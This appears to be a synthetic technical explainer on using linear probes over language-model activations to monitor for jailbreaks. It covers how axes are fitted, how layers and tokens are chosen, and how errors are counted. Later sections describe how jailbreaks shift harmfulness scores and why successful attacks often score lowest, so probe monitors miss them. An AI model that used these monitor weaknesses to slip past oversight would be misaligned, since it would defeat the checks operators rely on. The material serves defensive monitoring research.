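# Linear axes in language-model activations as monitors for jailbreaks and boundary testing

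## What the monitor reads and what it must tell apart

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or breaking into computers. People still find ways to phrase a request, or to lead up to it over a conversation, so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. A prompt or conversation built for that purpose is a jailbreak. Developers therefore add monitors, separate systems that watch for misuse while the model runs. Some monitors read the text, while others read the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. The simplest monitors of the second kind reduce these numbers to a single score by measuring how far they lie along one fixed direction, or axis.

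### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's list based on the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and usually has several thousand entries. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) examines three small open models, which have 28, 32 and 36 layers. In the 32-layer model, a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations.

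A monitor rarely needs the activations from every layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement from Google DeepMind, in which the monitor collects every token's activation at one layer near the middle of the model and computes a score from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can step in before the model continues its answer.

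An activation is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions in this space to sliders whose positions depend on the input. If one of those sliders corresponds to harmfulness, a monitor can read its position, which researchers call the projection score.

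### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Whether such a slider exists has to be tested. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Well-known early evidence came in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues studied the vectors that a language model assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", suggesting that a single direction represented gender.

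*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, which most monitors of this kind still use. A linear probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled activations, that outputs a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates plus an offset. Alain and Bengio worked with image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without changing it.

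The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on later, after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and it criticizes much of this literature. The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is close to unfalsifiable because defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.

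Their remedy is to define linear representation for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. The feature is linearly represented in that case if some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus an offset, predicts it on that data with an average error below a stated tolerance. A jailbreak monitor needs only this narrow claim, but the claim must hold on the prompts that real users will send. Older results give some reason for caution. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

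The choice of feature matters as much as the data. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes that classified them as the player's or the opponent's reached 99%. The model's activations contained the board information, but represented each piece by its owner rather than its color.

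Harmfulness looks like a promising candidate. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and the probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out prompts of the same sort. The study had only ten prompts per kind of harm, so it is better evidence that such directions can be found than of how well a monitor would perform.

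No one can yet predict which layer will work best. Alain and Bengio found that their image networks separated the classes better with every layer, as expected, since training pushed the last layer to separate those same classes. But in language models, Lee and colleagues report that probes for sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and refusal tend to do best around the middle layers. The mathematical arguments for linear structure concern the last layer, and no one has explained why these probes do better in the middle.

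A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information it detects, but not whether the model uses that information to produce an answer. This gap is serious for anyone trying to explain the model's behavior but smaller for monitoring, because a score that reliably tracks harmful requests is useful whether or not the model uses the information.

### Why read activations at all

One practical advantage of a probe is that it reuses activations the model has already computed while answering, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The only added computation is running the probe, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the computation.

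The other attraction is that activations may preserve the meaning of a request when its wording changes. A filter that looks for particular words fails as soon as a user picks different ones or switches language. Several studies suggest that the middle of a model is less easily thrown off:

- *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares sentences with their translations and finds more similar hidden states than for unrelated sentences, with the widest gap in the middle layers.
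- *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for paraphrases as well as translations, while randomly paired sentences had a similarity of zero at every layer.
- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) sets a harder test, pairing English sentences with Russian paraphrases that share neither script, language nor wording. The overlap in internal features peaked in the lower-middle layers of the model.

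These experiments used whole sentences that nobody had written to mislead a model. An attacker rewords a request to hide what it is, and its meaning may not survive that treatment equally well. There is some direct evidence that it can. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that a model's internal representation of harmfulness holds up better across varied instructions than its decision to refuse.

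### Five kinds of input

Most of what a monitor reads is ordinary use, such as a request to convert a cake recipe from cups to grams, and a workable monitor must not flag it.

Hard benign prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous. The standard example is a programmer asking how to kill, or stop, a Python process. A monitor that reacts to vocabulary will confuse such prompts with harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) is a test suite built around these cases, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

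In boundary testing, a user makes requests to find out where a model's limits are. For example, the user might ask which subjects the model will not discuss, and whether the answer would change for a teacher.

Openly harmful requests make no attempt at disguise: "Write a message that tricks my neighbor into telling me her bank password."

A jailbreak might present the same request as dialogue for a play. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt as one that attempts to violate the model's safety constraints or its order of precedence among instructions, so failed attempts count too. The types of attack it lists include disguising the wording, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, hiding its purpose behind a story or an academic frame, and escalating gradually over several turns.

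### Why boundary testing is the hardest to label

Training or testing a monitor requires labeled examples, and for boundary testing the label often depends on facts outside the text. A safety researcher, a bored teenager and a fraudster preparing an attack can all type the same question about what the model will refuse, but only the fraudster is a threat.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how well people can judge a user's purpose. It covers 609 real dialogues with Luda, a Korean social chatbot, which users had posted on a fan forum. Annotators sorted the dialogues into six categories by purpose. They saw no test in 300 of them. In the rest, they judged that users were running technical tests, seeking private information, trying to draw the chatbot into offensive or political talk, or trying to "tame" it into a romantic role. The annotators' agreement on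 purpose was 0.604, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.512, for technical tests, arguably the category nearest to boundary testing. These figures may overstate how well people agree, because the collection leaves out 30 further dialogues on which the annotators could not agree.

Choi and colleagues also gave the dialogues to GPT-4, which identified the purpose correctly 38% of the time and tended to label dialogues as tests when people had labelled them casual chat. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do much better. The disagreement among the human annotators is harder to fix, because it limits how far anyone can trust the labels used to judge a better model.

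The same difficulty arises wherever knowledge has both good and bad uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) sorted about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judging from the prompt alone. They concede that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. They also describe OpenAI's o3 model answering one prompt and refusing another that asked for identical information in slightly different words.

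*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate intent with a benchmark of 115 sets of prompts. Each set poses one underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with the subject and level of detail held as constant as possible. An axis that tracked only the subject would give all three versions much the same score. Even a perfect result would be limited, because the benign and malicious versions make their purpose plain, whereas real users often leave it out and some lie about it.

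Another response is to leave the difficult cases unlabeled. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which describes a monitor they built for the company Reflection AI. Their scheme treats writing a security patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if its purpose is. A language model works through a fixed series of questions about each passage, follows both branches where it is unsure, and assigns a label only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Passages without a verdict serve only as context. This is a sensible way to keep bad labels out of the training data, but the monitor's reported accuracy covers only the passages that received a verdict, and boundary testing is likely to be overrepresented among the rest.

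### Three questions a monitor may answer

Studies of "jailbreak detection" often measure different things. A monitor may be used to determine whether a request is harmful, whether someone is trying to get round the safeguards, or whether the attempt will succeed. The correct answers to these questions differ across the five kinds of input.

| Input | Is the request harmful? | Is someone trying to get round the safeguards? | Will the attempt succeed? |
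|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No | No | No attempt |
| Hard benign prompt | No | No | No attempt |
| Boundary testing | Often unclear | Sometimes | Often no attempt yet |
| Openly harmful request | Yes | No | Usually refused |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model and the attack |

Kramár and colleagues address the first question for requests to help with cyberattacks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) addresses the second by comparing the internal representations of jailbreak prompts with those of benign ones. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues address the third. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts and trained probes to predict, from the prompt's last token, which attempts would work. On attack types seen in training, accuracy exceeded 80% for three of the five models and was at least 70% for the other two, compared with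 50% for guessing. They labeled the attempts using the models' responses, so the same prompt can count as a success for one model and a failure for another.

A probe that detects plainly harmful prompts can still miss jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the model's refusal signal but leave its representation of harm intact, which suggests that a harm monitor could catch them. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts and none of 300 prompts that an attack had adapted.

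A study's title doesn't reliably show which question the study addresses. Nikolenko and colleagues describe their work as detecting jailbreaks, but the prompts they try to detect come from three collections of harmful requests, and they state that they did not check whether any prompt succeeded. Their results are mainly relevant to the first question.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor scores five benign prompts and five attacks. The benign prompts score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, where the 8 is for the programmer's prompt about the Python process. The attacks score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

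Judging the monitor requires both its false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts it flags, and its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags. With an alarm threshold of 5.5, it flags one of the five benign prompts and four of the five attacks, so its false-positive rate is 20% and its detection rate is 80%. At a threshold of 8.5, it no longer flags the programmer's prompt and the false-positive rate drops to zero, but the detection rate falls to 40%. At 3.5, it catches every attack but flags two benign prompts.

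AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The ten prompts form 25 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, and the attack scores higher in 21 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Even with this AUROC, the monitor misses three of the five attacks when the threshold is set to allow no false alarms.

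Published rates can differ in what they count. Alfano and colleagues report that their monitor detects 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign traces. A trace is the record of a whole session, which may contain many passages, so the detection rate is per passage and the false-positive limit is per session.

AUROC also depends on which benign prompts are used for comparison. Nikolenko and colleagues tested a score that measures how steadily the model's uncertainty about the next token falls or rises over the course of a prompt. Against everyday benign prompts, its AUROC averaged 0.94 on both Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. The average was only about 0.35 when the benign prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, which is worse than chance because the harmless prompt received the more alarming score more often than not.

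## How an axis is found and a prompt is scored

The scores in the ten-prompt example were assumed. A real monitor has to compute them from activations, using an axis already fitted to labelled prompts.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses a typical procedure. For each prompt, Tsatsos records the activations at one layer and averages them over the last eight tokens, which leaves a single vector x. For the model Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 entries. The probe's weights, one per entry, form the axis w, and together with the offset b they give the prompt's score:

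s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

The score depends only on the position of x along w, so differences from ordinary traffic in directions perpendicular to w do not change it, however large they are.

### Labelled prompts

Fitting picks up any consistent difference between the two groups of prompts, even one unrelated to harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) took harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only this difference reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before fitting, because a probe on the last token could otherwise have scored almost perfectly by detecting the punctuation mark.

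The number of prompts needed is less of an obstacle. Llorente-Saguer fitted each axis to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and the simplest method stopped improving at about 50 of each.

### Four ways to fit the axis

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the attack prompts and μ₀ that of the benign ones. The simplest axis runs from one average to the other:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

This difference of means takes no account of how much each coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to attacks. A corrected version, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, does:

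w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to coordinates that are noisy or mostly repeat information in others.

Logistic regression, the method Tsatsos uses, converts the score into an estimated probability of attack, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and searches for the weights that best fit the labels. With yᵢ = 1 for an attack and yᵢ = −1 for a benign prompt, it minimizes

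½‖w‖² + C(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ), where ℓᵢ = log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

The loss ℓᵢ is large when prompt i falls on the wrong side of the boundary and small when it falls well inside the right side. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, and a smaller C strengthens this constraint. Some constraint is needed because an activation usually has far more coordinates than there are training prompts, so many axes would separate those prompts perfectly. Tsatsos kept the software's default of C = 1. The OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that C = 0.001 worked best on activations from a version of GPT-4o. The right value depends on the scale of the activations, so it needs checking for each model.

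The last method starts from contrast pairs, such as a benign and a harmful version of the same request. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference vector dₖ for each pair. The axis is the first principal component of these differences, which is the vector v of length one that maximizes

(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + … + (v·dₙ)²

Squaring removes the sign, so v may point from benign to attack or the reverse, and it takes a few labelled prompts to tell which. Standard routines for principal components also subtract the average of the data first. If every difference is taken from benign to attack, subtracting the average removes the signal that v is meant to capture.

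### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with averages of (1, 0) for benign prompts and (3, 1) for attacks. Two new prompts, A and B, have activations (2.5, 1) and (1, 3).

The difference of means is w = (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (2, 0.5), which scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. This score can serve as the threshold, although an operator would normally set the threshold from the scores of benign traffic. Prompt A scores 6 and prompt B scores 5, so the monitor flags both.

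Now suppose that within each group the two coordinates vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 9. Multiplying the difference by Σ⁻¹ then divides each of its coordinates by that coordinate's variance, which gives w = (2, 1/9).

| Axis | Weights | Midpoint threshold | Prompt A (2.5, 1) | Prompt B (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 4.50 | 6.00, flagged | 5.00, flagged |
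| Covariance-corrected | (2, 1/9) | 4.06 | 5.11, flagged | 2.33, not flagged |

The corrected axis does not flag B because B's first coordinate equals the benign average. Only B's second coordinate, which is 3, is evidence of an attack. That coordinate has a standard deviation of 3, so if it follows a bell curve, about 16% of benign prompts have a value of 3 or higher. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1, and B lies two standard deviations below the attack average on it.

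With a midpoint threshold, the difference-of-means monitor assigns each prompt to the nearer average. B's squared distance is 9 from the benign average and 8 from the attack average, so B narrowly counts as an attack. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distances are 1 and 4.4, and B is clearly benign.

If both groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.84 for the difference of means and 0.92 for the corrected axis, the highest possible for any axis on this data. If we compute the first principal component from arbitrary pairs of prompts, ignoring the labels, its AUROC is only 0.61 because it points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where prompts vary most. Well-matched contrast pairs can fix this. If the second coordinate reflects the topic, and both prompts in a pair share a topic, subtracting their activations cancels most of that variation.

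Correlations between coordinates also affect the corrected axis. Suppose instead that both variances are 1 and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.5. The corrected axis becomes (2, 0), which ignores the second coordinate even though the two groups differ along it. Given the correlation, we would expect a prompt that is 2 higher on the first coordinate to be 1 higher on the second, so the second adds no information about which group the prompt belongs to.

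The drawback of the correction is that it requires an estimate of Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates. An estimate from 200 prompts has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the variances before inverting. A larger constant brings the result closer to the plain difference of means. A simpler fix is to rescale every coordinate to the same spread within the groups and then take the difference of means. This gives the same scores as the full correction in the example with variances of 1 and 9, but it would change nothing in the correlated example.

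### Choosing a layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *NeuroBreak* that similar concepts may lie along different directions in different layers, so every layer needs its own axis. The usual approach is to fit an axis at each layer and keep the layer that performs best. Some deployed monitors read several layers at once instead.

The result is misleading if "best" means best on the test prompts. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 100 prompts, luck typically moves a layer's measured accuracy by about four points in either direction. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 88%. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the monitor would still look more accurate than it is. On new prompts, the chosen layer would average 80%. Using test results to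 choose C or decide which tokens to read can inflate accuracy in the same way.

The remedy is to choose the layer without using the test prompts. Llorente-Saguer used 200 prompts to fit the axis, another 100 to choose the layer, and the rest for evaluation. Tsatsos divided the 450 prompts of XSTest into eight groups, keeping safe prompts, such as those about killing a Python process, together with the unsafe prompts that share their vocabulary. Each group served in turn as the test set. To choose the layer, Tsatsos fitted a difference-of-means axis on six of the remaining seven groups, scored it on the seventh, and repeated this until each of the seven had been left out once.

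The chosen layer depended heavily on which group was held out, ranging from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. This instability is harmless if many layers perform about equally well. Llorente-Saguer found that they did in three of four model families, with AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward. The exception was a small Qwen2.5 model with 24 layers, where AUROC fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 and recovered to about 0.97 at layer 22. Following the rule of thumb that middle layers work best would have produced a poor monitor for that model.

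### Choosing which tokens to read

A 500-token prompt produces 500 activations at the chosen layer, but the probe takes a single vector as input. Common ways to get one are to use the last token's activation, to average the activations of some or all tokens, or to max-pool, which means taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. A max-pooled vector can combine coordinates from many different tokens, so it may not match any activation the model computed.

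The case for the last token is that it comes after everything else, and so is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole prompt. Chat software also wraps each user message in fixed markers, and the last of these stands immediately before the model's reply. Reading at that point helps. Llorente-Saguer compared the options on four chat models, with thresholds that flagged 1% of benign prompts:

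- The last token of the bare prompt gave a detection rate of 69%.
- Max-pooling over the bare prompt gave 81%.
- The last token of the wrapped prompt gave 91%.

These were short, plainly worded requests. In a long prompt, the last activation may not retain everything that came earlier, since training rewards the model for carrying forward whatever helps it predict the text to come. If a user asks for something dangerous in the second paragraph and ends with a page of formatting instructions, the last activation could be mostly about formatting. A last-token probe may also track whether the model is about to refuse more than whether the request is harmful, since Zhao and colleagues found the signals for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. Jailbreaks are designed to stop the model from refusing, and probes that read only the final token do fail on some of them.

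Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful passage. If ten tokens in a thousand would each score 10 and the others 0, the average is 0.1. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging over all tokens, after scaling each activation to the same length, did substantially worse than reading the last token alone. Taking the highest token score would preserve the 10, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident, so this method will tend to raise more false alarms on long documents.

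### Whether different recipes find the same axis

Llorente-Saguer tested whether all sound methods find the same harmfulness direction in a model, as researchers often imply when they speak of "the" harmfulness direction. The test used 12 small open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each with a base version, a chat version and an "abliterated" version, which had been modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

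One comparison kept the activations the same and changed the fitting method. Llorente-Saguer set the difference of means against an axis fitted to maximize AUROC directly. The method adjusts w to raise the average of

1/(1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)))

over all pairs of a harmful prompt i and a benign prompt j. This is a smooth stand-in for AUROC's count of correctly ordered pairs. The two axes lay 9° apart on average, with a range of 1° to 25° across the models, and their mean AUROCs were nearly identical at 0.975 and 0.982. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the difference of means detected 71% of harmful prompts and the AUROC-fitted axis 80%. A strict threshold depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores, and a small turn of the axis can move those prompts a good deal.

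Changing the tokens affected the axis's direction far more. On the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared an axis fitted to max-pooled activations with one fitted to the last token, using the same wrapped prompts and layer. The angle between them averaged 73°. Random directions in spaces this large are almost always close to 90° apart, so the two axes are only weakly related.

Both axes still worked, each with an AUROC of at least 0.91 even on activations prepared for the other. This is possible because two groups can differ along many directions at once, just as the groups in the two-dimensional example differ along both coordinates.

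Llorente-Saguer also removed an axis by subtracting each activation's component along it, then fitted a new axis to what remained. For max-pooled activations, the average AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.60, and for last-token activations it fell to 0.78. Llorente-Saguer concludes that, for any one way of reading the tokens, the harm signal is concentrated along a single axis. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because removing the difference of means makes the averages of the two training groups identical. Logistic regression, for example, can then do no better on those prompts than to give each a probability of one half. The AUROC-based method used for the refit is not subject to exactly the same limit, but a steep drop was still to be expected however the model represents harm.

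A second removal test avoids this problem. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token axis from the max-pooled activations, and the AUROC after refitting changed by no more than 0.02. Removing the same axis from last-token activations lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40. Max pooling and last-token reading therefore rely on largely separate information, or at least on separate traces of the same information.

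The angle between two axes is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. In the Gemma-3 family, the base model's axis also lay 73° from the chat model's. When applied to the chat model, the base axis still had an AUROC of 0.92, but its detection rate at 1% false positives was 18%, compared with 75% for the chat model's own axis. The comparison between max-pooled and last-token axes reports only AUROC, so detection rates may have dropped similarly in some of the cases where AUROC was 0.91 or above.

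A monitor can therefore use an axis only with its layer, its rule for reading tokens and its input format. The prompts were all single English requests with no attempt at disguise, so the results give no evidence about how any of these axes would score a jailbreak.

### Using fewer labels, or none

Labelled examples of a new kind of misuse are often scarce, so methods that need fewer of them are useful. In one such method, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, the system gives the model a passage along with a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and fits a linear probe to the last activation before the model answers. The question makes the model more likely to represent the relevant concept at that point. The probe still needs labels, but on tasks that included detecting violence, harassment and factual errors, it did well with little training data and generalized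 well to new kinds of text. Prompted probing requires an additional run of the model over every passage, which gives up the main computational saving of probes. Placing the question after the passage reduces the extra computation when there are many categories to check, because the system can process the passage once and add each question separately.

Tillman and Mossing also tried the principal-component method on the differences between all pairs of training prompts. This gives the same direction as the first principal component of the activations themselves, so the method needs labels only to decide the sign. It relies on the question making the concept of interest the largest source of variation.

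A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, before any labels are used, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about half a million directions, of which about 64 were active for a typical token. They took each direction's highest value over the passage (max-pooling), kept the thousand or so directions whose averages differed most between the two groups, and fitted logistic regression to those. Only the last two steps use labels. This method did better than probing the raw activations, and they recommend it where a second run of the model would take too much compute. Earlier studies they review found little or no benefit from sparse autoencoders except with max-pooling, so part of the gain may come from the pooling.

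Methods fitted without harmful examples have performed much worse. Llorente-Saguer used the first principal component of benign activations as an axis. Its AUROC averaged 0.665, compared with 0.64 for a random axis, so the direction in which benign prompts vary most apparently has little to do with harm. Both averages are inflated because Llorente-Saguer used the test labels to decide which end of each axis counted as harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the principal component caught less than 5% of harmful prompts on every model.

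### Neurons as ready-made detectors

A more promising way to find an axis is to use the model's own neurons. A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It projects the incoming activation onto fixed weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get a single number (many current models multiply two such projections). It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the activation. Each neuron is in effect an axis that the model learned in training, and the difficulty is knowing which of the many thousands to read.

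Researchers can use labeled examples to select neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only a small, fixed number of neurons, to see how few were enough to detect a given feature. *NeST* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety, using a probe trained on harmful and benign prompts to select a sparse set of neurons in each layer. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a detector that uses such safety neurons to predict, before the model starts writing, whether its response will be harmful.

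Selecting neurons without labels requires a description of what each one does. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many researchers doubted that such descriptions could be accurate, since a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs.

Work published in November 2026 has weakened that objection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One of their neurons fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable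 Basis*, a study by the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text. A monitor needs a neuron that fires on a request to build a weapon but not on a museum catalog of weapons, which is a much harder distinction.

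Shone and Dunlap (2026) directly tested neurons as monitors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written as part of a fellowship program at Anthropic. They chose neurons in open models using automated descriptions, the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, and its effect on the output. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

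That makes neurons a reasonable first detector for a kind of misuse that a developer can describe clearly but has no examples of. The developer would still need benign prompts to set the threshold and some real attacks to measure the detection rate. Once the developer has 50 or 100 attacks, fitting an ordinary axis to the labelled prompts takes almost no extra work, and that axis will probably be a better monitor than the neurons.

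## Which concept an axis tracks: harm, refusal or the jailbreak itself

Designers name an axis after the concept they want it to track, such as harmfulness, but it may track something else that also differed between the training groups. Jailbreak research has mostly used four contrasts, the last two of which produce versions of a jailbreak axis.

| Axis | High-scoring group in training | Low-scoring group in training |
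|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| Refusal | Requests the model refuses | Requests the model answers |
| Jailbreak presence | Requests with a jailbreak added | The same requests without it |
| Jailbreak success | Jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreaks that failed |

A further candidate, the Assistant Axis, follows how closely a model keeps to its usual persona and is mainly useful over a whole conversation.

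The harmfulness and refusal contrasts are hard to keep apart, because a safety-trained model refuses most openly harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Training sets therefore tend to cover only two of the four possible combinations, the top left and the bottom right:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Most openly harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
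| Harmless request | Hard benign prompts refused by mistake | Ordinary use |

An axis fitted to separate openly harmful requests from ordinary use could track harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, and it would fit the training prompts equally well in each case. A successful jailbreak would help distinguish these cases because it would score high on a pure harm axis and low on a pure refusal axis.

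### Harmfulness of the request

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, examined what happens to a harmfulness score when a jailbreak works. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones while keeping most of the wording and sentence structure. Their axis is the average difference between the two versions' activations at the last token of the instruction. They scored other prompts by cosine similarity to this axis, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite.

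For harmful questions without a jailbreak, the similarity rose rapidly toward the end of the instruction. For successful jailbreaks, it was lower at that point on most models, with the largest drop on Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one on MPT 7B. By this measure, successful jailbreaks move harmful prompts closer to harmless ones. But the size of the drop poorly predicts how often a jailbreak works. A jailbreak built around poems caused some of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play jailbreak worked on over 96% of requests despite causing a smaller drop.

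Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar shift with a design that also includes jailbreak wording around harmless requests. They prepared 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in a plain version and a version wrapped in one of five kinds of jailbreak. Their main score, between 0 and 1, comes from a classifier made of decision trees rather than a linear axis. The classifier uses measurements of how much attention the model pays to a short marker inserted before the user's message. The effects they report for Llama-3.1-8B imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign ones by about 0.03. The AUROC for telling harmful from benign requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, while the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 5% to 27%.

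These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal intact. The conflict may be partly due to where in the prompt each study measured activations. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of using only the last one, the drop was smaller on every model except MPT 7B. As noted earlier, a "harmfulness" score measured at the end of the instruction may partly measure refusal.

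### Why successful attacks can score lowest

The most important result from Luo and colleagues comes from the 100 wrapped harmful requests alone, of which 27 succeeded on Llama and 73 failed. A random successful attack had a higher harmfulness score than a random failed one only 22% of the time (an AUROC of 0.220). If the score were a good warning of danger, successful attacks should score at least as high as failed ones.

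This ranking makes a filter less useful in practice. With a threshold that Luo and colleagues meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, a filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only four of the 27 that would have succeeded. That was still about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have stopped at the same false-alarm rate.

The reversal does not depend on their unusual way of reading attention. Four alternative scores, including one that measures how strongly the model favors the opening words of a refusal, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 at separating successful attempts from failed ones. On a Qwen model the main score's AUROC was even lower, at 0.078, though with only ten successes. On Mistral it was close to chance, at 0.470, but Mistral answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so wrapping the requests could change little.

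A selection effect probably accounts for much of this. If a model refuses the requests it represents as harmful, the harmful requests it does answer will tend to be the ones it represents as less harmful. The plain requests show the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.128, although only five of them succeeded. The relationship stayed negative after Luo and colleagues controlled for the score and outcome of each request's plain version, so it can't be explained entirely by milder requests both scoring lower and succeeding more often.

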